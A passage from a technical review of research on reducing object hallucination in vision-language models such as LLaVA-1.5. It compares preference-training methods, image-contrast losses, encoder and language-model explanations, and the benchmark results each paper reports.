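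The same experiment counts against the strongest form of the theory, that a model can learn nothing through DPO from answers it didn't write. After the first round, 146 of the 300 descriptions mentioned an absent object, and a second round with reference answers still halved that number. The strongest form could still hold if most of the learning came from the hallucinated answers, which the model had written itself.

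Accurate labels also mattered more than extra pairs. When Yu and colleagues kept the prompts they would otherwise have dropped, the training set nearly doubled, but the results got worse. The hallucination rate rose from 13.7% to 19.0% on Object HalBench and from 34% to 65% on MMHal-Bench, above the 61% the model started with. When all five answers to a prompt contained a hallucination, so did the one marked as better, and training reinforced that hallucination.

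*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* shortens each sample in a pair to a single sentence. Peng, Yang and colleagues noticed that hallucinated objects become more common towards the end of a description, and that removing one from the second sentence led to fewer in later sentences. In their 2025 method, SENTINEL, the model writes several candidates for the next sentence, and two object detectors check every object mentioned. A sentence can be the positive sample if both detectors find its objects, or the negative sample if it mentions an object that neither finds. The method ignores objects on which the detectors disagree. It then adds an accurate sentence to the description and repeats the process for the next one.

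Training on 8,600 of these pairs cut the smaller LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 52.7% to 4.3%, and training on 7,000 cut the larger model's rate from 46.0% to 3.3%. General question answering barely changed. The text before each pair made a large difference. When Peng and colleagues built the pairs on descriptions that already contained a hallucination, the smaller model's rate fell only to 14.3%.

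They also had GPT-4 reword both sentences in all 8,600 pairs. If style were the main problem, this should have raised the rate sharply, but it rose only from 4.3% to 4.8%, or one or two descriptions in 300. The two tests changed different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Yu and colleagues'. GPT-4 reworded individual sentences, while a reference answer is an entirely different description. Who chose the words may matter less than whether the two answers differ mainly at the mistake.

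A fixed set of samples also goes out of date, because a model's mistakes change as it trains. *OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes new pairs of better and worse answers throughout training. At each step the model writes 16 answers to a prompt, a language model scores them against a reference answer, and the method pairs answers whose scores are far apart. If all 16 are poor, the reference answer is used as the better one. The prompts come from a set of 8,730 samples. In the paper's tests, the model kept improving with fresh pairs but got worse when trained for more rounds on fixed data.

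OViP's results also show how much the conclusion depends on the measure. All the figures below are Liu, Wang and colleagues' measurements of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

| Training | Object HalBench | Coverage on AMBER | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 50.0% | 0 |
| HALVA | 43.4% | 52.9% | 9.1 |
| DPO on fixed data | 26.6% | 48.9% | 1.7 |
| OPA-DPO | 6.4% | 45.2% | −5.6 |
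| OViP | 33.2% | 51.1% | 9.6 |

The index adds up rescaled gains on five benchmarks, and for descriptions it counts coverage as well as errors. By this index HALVA, which trains on artificial errors, does nearly as well as OViP, and OPA-DPO makes the model worse than it was before training. Liu, Wang and colleagues designed the index themselves, and a user who cares only about false statements would still choose OPA-DPO. But the evidence that a model's own mistakes make the best samples comes mostly from scores that don't measure what a description leaves out.

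### Whether the pair makes the model use the image

A pair can contain the model's own mistake and still teach it nothing about looking. To see why, it helps to have a short name for how much more probable training has made an answer $y$ to an image $v$:

$$R(v, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid v, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid v, x)}$$

The DPO loss for one pair is then $-\ln \sigma\big(R(v, y^+) - R(v, y^-)\big)$. Suppose the worse description of the kitchen mentions a microwave and the better one doesn't. Training could teach the model to check the image for microwaves, or to mention them less often in any kitchen. The second can reduce the loss just as much, but the model will then also leave out microwaves that are there.

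Wang, Zhou and colleagues' *mDPO* (2024) added a loss that this kind of rule can't reduce. It keeps the text the same and changes the image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\ln \sigma\big(R(v, y^+) - R(v', y^+)\big)$$

where $v'$ is an altered image that the description no longer fits. In mDPO it was a random crop of the original. If training changes the probability of a description by the same amount whatever the image shows, the two terms are equal and the loss stays at its starting value of 0.693. It can fall only if the change depends on the image.

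OViP combines a loss of this type, which compares two images, with ordinary DPO, which compares two texts. Liu, Wang and colleagues removed each in turn. Their combined index was 4.3 with both losses, 4.2 without the text comparison, and −2.3 without the image comparison. When they started from a model already trained with DPO, the corresponding figures were 7.9, 7.7 and 4.6. In both cases, removing the image comparison lowered the index far more than removing the text comparison.

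More recent work reports that DPO makes models "context-blind", but the evidence is less direct than the name suggests. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, measured how strongly a trained model prefers the faithful answer, first with a helpful piece of text in the prompt and then without it. If $c$ is the full input, image included, and $c'$ is the input without that text, their measure is

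$$\text{gain} = \big[R(c, y^+) - R(c, y^-)\big] - \big[R(c', y^+) - R(c', y^-)\big]$$

For DPO and two of its variants, the gain was mostly close to zero, and models with a higher gain hallucinated less. Ko and colleagues point out that DPO compares two answers to one fixed input, so nothing in it makes the preference grow when the input becomes more informative. However, they removed only text and left the image in place, so the result shows that DPO makes little use of added text and only suggests that it neglects the image.

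Adding a term to the loss increased the gain from training on SENTINEL's data. On Object HalBench, the hallucination rate fell from 5.9% to 4.8% for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 and from 2.5% to 1.6% for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL. The samples were the same, so the improvement came from the loss, but it amounts to about three descriptions in 300 for each model.

### A flaw in the image-contrast loss

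The image-contrast loss borrows its form from DPO, but DPO's derivation doesn't support it. The term that cancels in that derivation is $\beta \ln Z(v, x)$, where

$$Z(v, x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid v, x)\, e^{r(v, x, y)/\beta}$$

and $r$ is an answer's hidden score. $Z$ is an average over every answer the starting model could give, which makes it impractical to compute. With two different images it no longer cancels, and the loss should be

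$$\mathcal{L}^{*}_{\text{image}} = -\ln \sigma\left(R(v, y^+) - R(v', y^+) + \beta \ln \frac{Z(v, x)}{Z(v', x)}\right)$$

Methods such as mDPO leave out the last term. Liu, Song and colleagues, and Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, object that this omission shifts every comparison by an unknown amount that differs from sample to sample.

It is hard to say how much harm the missing term does. Deng and colleagues found that the image-contrast loss scored lower than ordinary DPO, by 1.97 points with one set of images and 0.56 with another. But the two losses also differ in what they compare, so the missing term may not explain the lower scores. The OViP results suggest that the image-contrast loss is useful even though it doesn't follow from DPO's derivation.

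Both teams propose repairs. Liu, Song and colleagues give the second image a correct answer of its own. If $y$ is right for $v$ and $y'$ is right for $v'$, the central part of their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sym}} = -\ln \sigma\big(R(v, y) - R(v, y')\big) - \ln \sigma\big(R(v', y') - R(v', y)\big)$$

Each comparison now involves a single image, so $Z$ cancels. A blanket rule about words still can't lower the loss, because it widens one of the differences by exactly as much as it narrows the other, and the total never drops below its starting value of 1.386. Deng and colleagues instead show the model both images at once and tell it which one to answer about. The input is then the same for both answers, so $Z$ cancels again.

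Liu, Song and colleagues trained the smaller LLaVA-1.5 with each loss on preference data from the same 21,400 images and prompts.

| | Before | DPO on two texts | mDPO | Symmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, descriptions with an absent object | 56.5% | 12.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucinated answers | 56.2% | 49.0% | 50.0% | 42.7% |
| AMBER, accuracy on yes/no questions | 71.8% | 71.3% | 80.6% | 82.6% |
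| HallusionBench, accuracy | 41.7% | 40.2% | 42.8% | 44.3% |

DPO on two texts gave the descriptions with the fewest hallucinations but no gain in accuracy on AMBER's questions or on HallusionBench, both of which require a model to check something specific. The two methods that also vary the image did better on both. This would be expected if comparing texts mainly teaches a model to be careful about what it mentions. Liu, Song and colleagues explain the description results differently. They suspect that the machine-written captions behind their samples were unreliable on fine detail, which Object HalBench tests more severely than yes/no questions do. Coverage might have decided between the two explanations, but their results don't include it.

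### Images built from the model's mistakes

How much a model learns from an altered image depends on the alteration. A model can tell a crop or a newly generated picture from the original by its framing or style, without checking any object in it. Deng and colleagues therefore edit the original photograph, in most samples to make a hallucinated detail from the worse answer true. If that answer wrongly mentions a microwave, an image-editing model adds one to the kitchen and leaves the rest alone. The worse answer is now correct for the edited photograph, and the better answer is no longer complete or accurate.

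Deng and colleagues made 19,453 edited samples and compared them with 21,400 samples whose second image came from a text-to-image model. On a similarity scale where identical images score 100, the edited photographs averaged 94.7 against their originals and the generated images averaged 72.9. They trained two open 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave and LLaVA-OneVision, with six different losses. The edited samples gave the higher average over five benchmarks in all twelve combinations of model and loss, even though there were fewer of them. Their advantage over the generated samples was small, between 0.1 and 1.2 points. With the team's own loss, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave went from 59.1 to 62.8 with generated images and to 63.4 with edited ones, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the editing.

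In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove objects from photographs instead of adding them. They mask an object repeatedly until a detector no longer finds it. LLaVA-1.5 then describes the masked photograph ten times. They keep the image if at least five of the descriptions still mention the missing object, as often happens when a sink is masked in a bathroom. They use these images to build sentence pairs much like SENTINEL's, and the model writes both sentences.

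This lowered the smaller LLaVA-1.5's score on Object HalBench from 52.7% to 4.0% and the larger one's from 46.0% to 2.9%. When Yang, Guo and colleagues masked each object only once, the smaller model's score fell only to 9.2%, which they attributed to remaining traces of the object that made some labels ambiguous. They also made a test from about 800 masked photographs, chosen because several different models hallucinated on them. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 mentioned the missing object in 68.6% of its descriptions before training, 38.8% after SENTINEL and 18.8% after HII-DPO. The comparison favours HII-DPO because its training images were made in the same way, though from other photographs.

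HII-DPO still compares two texts about one image. A model could reduce the loss by learning not to mention sinks in bathrooms, and the main results don't include coverage, which would reveal this. Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried adding an image-contrast loss to SENTINEL's training, with the masked photograph as $v'$. The hallucination rate fell to 1.5% on Object HalBench and to 8.6% on the masked-photograph test. Accuracy on VQAv2, a general question-answering benchmark, fell from 78.4% to 77.0%. They think this kind of loss also makes descriptions shorter. When an object disappears from the image, most of the original description remains true, but the loss lowers the probability of all of it.

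Matching each answer to an image where it is right should avoid this problem, and *DreamRealm* (2026) is based on this idea. It collects hallucinations from the model it will train, uses them to guide edits to the image, and teaches the model to connect each hallucinated answer with the visual conditions that would make it correct. The sentence about the microwave is then wrong for one kitchen and right for another. People approved all 43,483 edited pairs, which cover 22 types of visual task. The method improved three models on tests of perception and hallucination, and with Qwen3.5-9B it beat earlier methods on seven of eight measures. Qwen3.5-9B is much newer than LLaVA-1.5, so the approach does more than fix the weaknesses of 2023 models. However, the set is nine times as large as OPA-DPO's, so it doesn't show that a few samples are enough.

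### Kind and number compared

Most headline comparisons change the number of samples, the loss and the source of the answers at once. They also mix scores from different evaluations. The public RLAIF-V model's hallucination rate on Object HalBench is 7.8% in Peng and colleagues' comparison, 9.4% in Liu, Wang and colleagues', 9.9% in Liu, Song and colleagues' and 14.7% in Yu and colleagues'. SENTINEL scores 4.3% in its own paper and 5.5% in Yang, Guo and colleagues' tests. Differences of a point or two between the leading methods therefore mean very little.

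Experiments that hold the number of samples fixed give firmer support. One is Yu and colleagues' exchange of answers. In another, Ko and colleagues trained the smaller LLaVA-1.5 on SENTINEL's pairs with and without the accurate sentences that came before each pair. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 5.9% with those sentences and 27.4% without them. The labels were identical, but without the earlier sentences the model was learning to choose between fragments from the middle of a description as if they were complete answers.

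The number of samples still matters. Peng and colleagues' error rate kept falling as they went from 1,000 to 8,600 pairs. When they mixed 6,000 of their pairs into HA-DPO's data, the rate fell from 37.0% to 8.0%. Better samples seem to make each additional one more useful, which is a reason to collect more of them.

It is more doubtful that they could remove hallucination altogether. HII-DPO leaves errors in nearly a fifth of descriptions on its own test, despite the word "eliminate" in its subtitle, and Deng and colleagues warn against treating their work as "a complete solution". Training on a model's own answers is also limited because, as Yu and colleagues observe, DPO only makes answers that the starting model could already give more or less likely. If all five of a model's answers to a prompt are wrong, their method drops the prompt, so the mistakes a model makes every time never enter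 the training set. OPA-DPO and OViP fill this gap with corrected or reference answers, but DPO has the most trouble learning from these. LLaVA-1.5 already described many images correctly some of the time, which is probably why a few thousand pairs helped it so much. A model that never picks up a detail from the image has no correct answer of its own for training to favour.

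## The case that samples cannot reach the cause

A label shows which words in an answer are wrong, but not why the model produced them. Suppose the vision encoder represents a bread bin in the kitchen photograph almost as it would a microwave. If developers keep the encoder frozen, training on the label "no microwave" can only make the language model less likely to mention microwaves, and the encoder's error remains. Researchers who argue this way think that training on samples treats a symptom, but they disagree about the cause. Some blame the vision encoder, while others blame the language model's tendencies, how it uses the visual detail it receives, or its original training data.

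How much this counts against samples depends on where the fault is. If a detail never reaches the language model, no labelled answer can restore it. If the detail arrives but the model doesn't use it, the right samples might correct the fault, because training can change the weights responsible for it.

### Whether the vision encoder is at fault

CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, can be tested without a language model. One half of CLIP turns an image into a vector, the other half turns a caption into a vector, and the similarity of the two vectors measures how well the caption fits the image. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, gave CLIP 1,500 photographs, each with one correct caption and 27 wrong ones. GPT-4 made the wrong captions by adding absent objects to the correct one, or by removing or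 altering real ones. The version of CLIP in LLaVA-1.5 gave the correct caption the highest score 23.3% of the time, compared with 3.6% for random guessing.

They attribute this to CLIP's original training, which contrasted each caption with captions of other images. A model can make those distinctions without checking for every object, since it can tell a kitchen from a beach without looking for microwaves. This is the missing-negatives argument applied to an earlier stage of training. When they fine-tuned CLIP on 16,000 images with the new kind of wrong captions, its score rose to 88.8%, and it did about as well on photographs of objects outside COCO's 80 categories. Fine-tuning on only 160 images raised a CLIP model's score from about 20% to 60%.

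Negative samples can therefore correct the encoder's fault, at least on this test. LLaVA-1.5 benefited much less. Liu, Ji and colleagues retrained it from scratch with the improved encoder, and its score on AMBER's object-existence questions rose from 83.5 to 94.2. But the share of its AMBER descriptions containing a hallucination fell only from 35.4% to 31.7%, and coverage dropped from 52.2% to 50.9%.

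Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, replied that CLIP had the information all along. They used the same captions and an untrained CLIP, and changed only the scoring. If $C(s)$ is CLIP's score for a caption $s$, and $n_1, \dots, n_N$ are the nouns in it, their score is

$$F(s) = \frac{C(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} C(n_i)}{N+1}$$

Mentioning a microwave that isn't in the image may hardly change the vector for a long sentence, but the word "microwave" on its own should fit the image badly. On the COCO photographs, scoring the nouns as well as the whole sentence raised accuracy from 22.6% to 62.2% without any training. CLIP trained on the wrong captions still did better, reaching 84.0% in the researchers' own reproduction, and they accept that training may improve the encoder.

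LLaVA-1.5 may have gained so little partly because it uses only CLIP's image half. Training on the wrong captions changed how CLIP's text half represents hallucinated captions, so part of the jump from 23% to 89% may have happened there.

Oh and Hwang's other evidence is weaker. They cite a drop in LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE's COCO questions from 85.4% to 81.2% with the improved encoder. The second figure is almost certainly a misprint in the 2024 results, which also give a precision of 90.9% and a recall of 85.1%. Half of the questions are about absent objects, so those figures imply an accuracy of about 88%, which would be a gain. Oh and Hwang also used their score to filter a model's training data. At one filtering level, accuracy on POPE rose from 50.6% to 55.5%, but the other four levels left it between 50.1% and 51.8%, and guessing gives 50%.

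The two studies can both be right, because a vector can contain information in a form that the rest of the model doesn't use. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often this happens. They used probes, small classifiers that detect a particular piece of information in a model's internal numbers. When a model answered wrongly, they checked whether it had represented the relevant object and attribute, such as colour or material. They estimate that the evidence was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. By these estimates, the models never represented the evidence in the remaining errors, roughly 16% for LLaVA and 30% for Qwen.

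*NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that CLIP alone was right on 83% of the random POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong, and concluded that the language model was the main cause of hallucination. This is weak evidence in the encoder's favour, because most of those errors weren't hallucinations. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that about 82% of the questions concerned objects that were in the image but that LLaVA-1.5 had missed, so answering "yes" every time would have scored almost as well as CLIP did. On the questions where LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated an absent object, CLIP was right only about 15% of the time.

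Two papers offer more direct evidence that poor vision causes hallucination. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) degraded LLaVA-1.5's visual features by adding noise to the image, shrinking it to 112 by 112 pixels, or substituting a weaker version of CLIP, and found that this led to more errors on POPE. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested ten kinds of hallucination and found that the choice of encoder made a significant difference. Neither result shows how much of the ordinary error rate comes from the encoder, and the remedy in *Beyond Language Priors* is itself fine-tuning that contrasts hallucinated cases with correct ones.

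### Testing the parts one at a time

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tried to find how much each part of LLaVA contributes to hallucination by testing the parts separately. To test the language model, they replaced the image with a written list of what it showed. To test CLIP, they had it choose between a true statement and a false one. Guessing would score about 50% on every test below.

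| Accuracy | Objects (POPE, adversarial) | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B, given the image | 85.1% | 64.7% | 67.6% |
| Its language model, given the facts as text | 99.7% | 68.3% | 63.2% |
| CLIP alone | 86.0% | 61.6% | 60.2% |

They concluded that the language model is reliable when it has correct information, and that hallucination mainly comes from the encoder or the connector. The object scores are weaker support for this than they appear to be, because a model that has just read a list of everything in the kitchen only needs to check whether "microwave" is on it. A language prior causes errors when the visual evidence is weak or ambiguous, and a written list removes the ambiguity. The conclusion doesn't hold for attributes and relations, since the 7-billion-parameter language model got about a third of those answers wrong even when it was given the facts. The 13-billion-parameter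 version did better, at 75.4% and 84.3%.

The connector lost very little information about what the images showed. A classifier that sorted ImageNet photographs by their content was right 72.0% of the time using the 13-billion-parameter model's image vectors before the connector, and 70.8% using those after it. However, the converted vectors had almost no similarity to the language model's own vectors for matching captions (between 0.03 and 0.06, where 1 means the same direction). When Jing and colleagues trained the connector to bring the two closer, adversarial POPE accuracy fell from 85.1% to between 84.3% and 84.6%, depending on the version. This suggests that poor alignment is not the cause of hallucination they suspected it to be, at least for objects. The language model has presumably learned to use image vectors that are very different from its word vectors.

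They also fine-tuned CLIP on machine-written false captions, much as Liu, Ji and colleagues had done. LLaVA's accuracy rose from 64.7% to 67.7% on attributes but fell from 67.6% to 67.0% on relations.

Alignment between a model's visual and language representations may matter more for concepts rarely described in its training data. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) finds that a model can fail to recognise a concept that both its encoder and its language model represent, if the concept is missing from the paired images and text used in fine-tuning. The paper argues that greater scale is unlikely to align the two. Samples could fix such failures, but perhaps only for the concepts they contain.

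Researchers probably can't separate the errors caused by the vision encoder neatly from those caused by the language model. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, weakened the visual features in three models built on CLIP and found that the language model could largely make up for it. *Watch Closely* (2025) points out that the language model can also compound an encoder's mistake by inventing further objects that go with it. A better encoder might therefore prevent some errors that look like language habits, and a better language model might hide some of the encoder's faults.

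### The language model's habits

If the evidence usually reaches the language model, something inside it must sometimes override that evidence. Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, looked for the place where this happens. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, including the image. The feed-forward part then works on each token separately, and earlier research suggests that it stores facts learned in training. Each part adds its output to a running total $h$:

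$$\tilde{h} = h + \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = \tilde{h} + \text{FFN}(\tilde{h})$$

Because the parts add up, a researcher can convert the running total into word scores before and after each part, and see how far that part moved the model towards the right answer. Guo, Tang and colleagues did this for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on 50 adversarial POPE questions, of which it got 40 right and 10 wrong. Attention pushed towards the right answer in both groups, by 1.2 on average when the model was right and 0.8 when it was wrong. The feed-forward parts of layers 16 to 22 pushed towards the right answer by 8.4 when the model was right, and away from it by 3.5 when it was wrong. They therefore describe these layers as the source of language priors that override the visual input.

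Ten wrong answers are weak evidence that these layers are the source of language priors. The same layers also contributed most to the right answers, so calling them the source is an interpretation. Whenever a model gives a wrong answer, some part of it must have contributed to that answer.

The proposed remedy, FADE, needs no training and scales down the feed-forward output at a chosen layer while the model answers. It reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 49.8% to 46.6%, but coverage also fell, from 80.6% to 78.7%. In two 2025 models, CHAIR-S did not improve. It stayed at 36.6% with Qwen2.5-VL 7B and rose from 29.2% to 31.0% with InternVL3-8B. A finer intervention may do better. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) identified, in each of five models, one group of components that supports grounded answers and another that supports hallucinated ones.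 Suppressing the second group cut object hallucination by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by no more than two points.

None of this shows that samples can't help. Fine-tuning and DPO adjust the weights in the feed-forward layers whenever developers leave the language model unfrozen, so training can reach the fault if it is in those layers.

Vision-language models also hallucinate more towards the end of a long description. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) suggested that this happens because the model runs out of things to describe. They tested LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL on 500 COCO photographs. In one experiment, they cropped each photograph to about a third of its area, which left fewer objects in view. In another, they put two sentences describing the image into the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes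 made hallucinations appear earlier in the answer. A common explanation for the late rise, that small errors accumulate, would not by itself predict this.

They suggest that a model pushed to give a complete answer without repeating itself adds likely objects. When they gave a model five different prompts for an image, roughly 70% of its hallucinated mentions were of objects it invented in at least two of the five answers. They also made the models continue past their natural ending with the words "There is also", which tends to produce an invented object, and recorded how attention was spread over the image at that point. In LLaVA-1.5, similarity to this attention pattern separated hallucinated objects from real ones better than position in the answer did (82 against 71, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect).

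Their remedy lowers the probability of suspect objects during generation, without any training. But labelled samples can also reach this cause. SENTINEL's sentence pairs, which worked well on LLaVA-1.5, train a model at the point where it is under pressure to add something. However, a model could also satisfy this training by stopping sooner.

### What the original training data leaves behind

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, suspected that models hallucinate partly because of what they learned from their first training images. Their benchmark, POPEv2, takes 500 photographs from the widely used COCO training set and covers one object in each with a black patch. The model must say whether the object is there. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 correctly said "no" for only 49% of the covered objects. Newer models did better, but size didn't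 help. In the Qwen2-VL family from 2024, the 2-billion-parameter model was right about 94% of the covered objects, the 7-billion one 78%, and the 72-billion one 64%.

Covering up a laptop may leave a desk and someone's hands in a typing position visible, and a model could guess the laptop from those. The test shows that models rely on context over the pixels in the image, but it can't by itself establish whether a wrong "yes" comes from a learned association or from memory of the training photograph.

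Li, Zhou and colleagues then trained probes on ordinary images and applied them to the covered ones. A probe on the last layer's internal numbers was right about 95% of the time, compared with 81% for the model's own answers. They therefore attribute the fault to the output head, the final step that converts those numbers into a probability for each word. In captions, this step also gave higher scores to absent objects that often appear with the ones shown, such as a television when the photograph shows a remote control.

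Their remedy is called Obliviate. The model describes its own training images again, and a script compares each description with the correct one. Where the model has invented an object, the script cuts out the surrounding phrase $\delta$, such as "there is also a clock on the wall". Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha \sum_{\delta} \ln \pi_\theta(\delta \mid v, x, y'_{<\delta})$$

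where $y'_{<\delta}$ is what the model wrote before the phrase, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second term. Supervised fine-tuning has a minus sign in front of the logarithm, and here it is missing, so training makes the invented phrases less likely. The first term keeps the model producing correct answers. Only the output head changes, which is about 2% of the model's parameters.

The table shows the effect on three models. Li, Zhou and colleagues don't list the share of visible objects recognised after training, but it follows from their other figures.

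| Model, before → after Obliviate | "No" to a covered object | "Yes" to a visible object | Descriptions with an absent object (Object HalBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 49.0% → 84.2% | 95.4% → 82.0% | 46.7% → 34.7% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 77.8% → 90.4% | 96.2% → 92.2% | 15.7% → 15.3% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 64.2% → 90.4% | 94.6% → 85.0% | 15.4% → 15.2% |

All three models became more accurate overall, but they also missed more objects in plain view. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from a higher threshold for answering "yes", like the one HA-DPO produced in MiniGPT-4. The two Qwen2-VL models' descriptions hardly changed. LLaVA-1.5's descriptions improved, and a shift in its yes/no answers can't explain that.

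Obliviate is also hard to use as evidence against samples, because it trains on them. The invented phrases are negative samples from the model's own output, and using more of them helped. LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 40.7% after training with 1,000 hallucinated captions and 34.7% with 12,000. The work does show that it matters which part of the model the training changes. On POPEv2, the F1 of LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, rose from 81.9 to 83.4 when training changed only the output head, and fell to 80.4 when it changed the whole model.

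### Looking in the right place and answering wrongly

In *P2-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish failures of perception from failures of "perceptual processing". Perception fails when the encoder doesn't capture a detail or the model lacks the knowledge to recognise it. Perceptual processing fails when the model has captured the key evidence but still answers wrongly. In one form of this, which they call the "perceptual bottleneck", the model gives a wrong answer despite attending to the right part of the image.

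TextVQA is a set of questions about text in photographs, with boxes that mark where the answers are. Dividing the average attention inside the box by the average attention outside it gave a ratio of 14.7 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. On questions where the ratio was above 14, the model was right only 66.3% of the time. After ordinary DPO on human-made preference pairs, that figure was 65.7%.

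Zhang, Li and colleagues think ordinary pairs fail because the two answers differ only in wording. If both answers depend on the image to about the same degree, their effects on the image-processing parts of the model largely cancel out. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives some independent support to the idea that the fault lies after the encoder. In 83 cases where changing the image hardly affected the answer, probes on the encoders of six models could still tell the changed image from the original 72% to 79% of the time. However, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and noticing that a picture has changed is easier than representing the detail a question asks about.

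P2-DPO's remedy is preference training on pairs that the model generates itself. The method crops the region of the image that the model attends to. The model writes the better answer from the original image and the crop, and the worse answer from a copy of the image with that region partly erased. A second kind of pair contrasts answers to clean and noisy images. An additional loss rewards the model for assigning the better answer a higher probability when it has the crop than when the region is erased. Other methods use an image-contrast loss for much the same reason.

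After this training, LLaVA-1.5 answered 70.1% of the high-attention questions correctly, and the share of its AMBER descriptions containing a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 26.7%. For Qwen2.5-VL, a 2025 model, that share fell from 29.0% to 24.9% at 7 billion parameters and from 39.1% to 38.2% at 3 billion. These gains came from a better kind of sample, even though the argument began with the claim that samples miss the cause. Zhang, Li and colleagues make the same point when they describe these failures as "last-mile" errors that suit self-correction.

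Some of these errors may not be failures of processing. A model can attend to a road sign whose letters are too small for it to read. A separate crop gives those letters more of the encoder's input, so the better answer may contain detail that isn't visible in the original image at the size the model receives it. Training the model to give that answer without the crop would then teach it to guess. The gain of almost four points suggests that at least some of the detail was available without the crop.

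### Detail that never reaches the language model

LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every image to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14. Suppose the kitchen photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and the clock on the oven takes up 60 of them. After shrinking, the clock is five pixels wide, about a third of one patch, and a photograph taken at 3:05 may look the same to the encoder as one taken at 8:05. Call the two images $v_1$ and $v_2$, and the encoder's output $E$. With a frozen encoder,

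$$E(v_1) = E(v_2) \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \pi_\theta(y \mid v_1, x) = \pi_\theta(y \mid v_2, x) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here $\theta$ covers the connector and the language model. However they are trained, the model will give "3:05" the same probability for both photographs, so it can't be reliably right about both. If shrinking the photographs has already made them identical, training the encoder won't help either. This is the only version of the argument that holds however good the samples are.

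Training samples can also increase hallucination. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, reports that hallucination fell significantly when the model received images at 448 by 448 pixels. The paper suggests that a few errors in the training data do little harm, but that when the data describes a lot of detail the model can't make out, "the model *learns* to hallucinate". This fits how supervised fine-tuning works. If the correct answer gives the time on a clock in the image, the loss falls when the model states a plausible time, whether or not it can read the clock.

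*HallE-Control* (2023) found that the first LLaVA's captions contained steadily fewer hallucinations as input resolution increased. The captions also covered more of the objects in the image, so the model wasn't just saying less. A larger language model helped only a little. Many newer models, including LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL, adapt the resolution to the image. This probably helps them score better than LLaVA-1.5 on POPEv2, although they also differ from it in many other ways.

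Samples can't recover the missing detail, but they can teach a model to give a faithful answer, such as "the clock is too small to read", instead of a false one. To write that label, an annotator has to know what this particular model can't make out. An annotator who zooms in on the original photograph will read the time and record it as the correct answer, producing a positive sample that teaches the model to guess.

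## Does hallucination keep falling as samples are added?

The largest labelled set made to reduce hallucination is probably the one in *Generate, but Verify*, the 2025 paper that introduced the REVERSE method. Its 1.3 million samples have about five questions and answers each, with 3.8 million correct answers and 2.9 million hallucinated ones in total. On the AMBER benchmark, the ordinary 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in 36.4% of its descriptions, and the version trained on this set did so in 36.3%. If hallucination came mainly from a shortage of such samples, a set this large should have reduced it a great deal.

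Much smaller sets have achieved far more with the same model, so this result alone doesn't show that adding samples is useless. Better evidence comes from experiments that vary the number of samples but not the method.

### What the 1.3 million samples taught

The REVERSE set starts from the 665,000 samples used to train LLaVA-1.5 to follow instructions. These samples contain only answers meant to be correct. For yes/no and counting questions, a script produced a wrong version of the answer. For most longer answers, GPT-4o-mini replaced a phrase with a plausible false one.

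In the answers, a new token marks the start of each key phrase, and another marks its end and labels it "confident" or "unconfident". In a description of the kitchen photograph, "a refrigerator" would end with the confident token and "a microwave" with the unconfident one. The sample stops right after an unconfident token, because the rest of the answer might no longer make sense.

The loss is the one for supervised fine-tuning with a weight $w_k$ on each token:

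$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k \ln \pi_\theta(y_k \mid v, x, y_{<k})$$

The loss weight is 0 for the words of a false phrase and 1 for everything else, including the tags. If the model gives "microwave" a probability of 0.3 when the image doesn't show one, the loss doesn't directly lower that probability. The model learns only to put the unconfident tag after "a microwave". The experiment therefore tests whether a model can learn to tag errors. It is little evidence of what could be achieved by training on 2.9 million hallucinated answers with a loss like DPO's, which makes such answers less likely.

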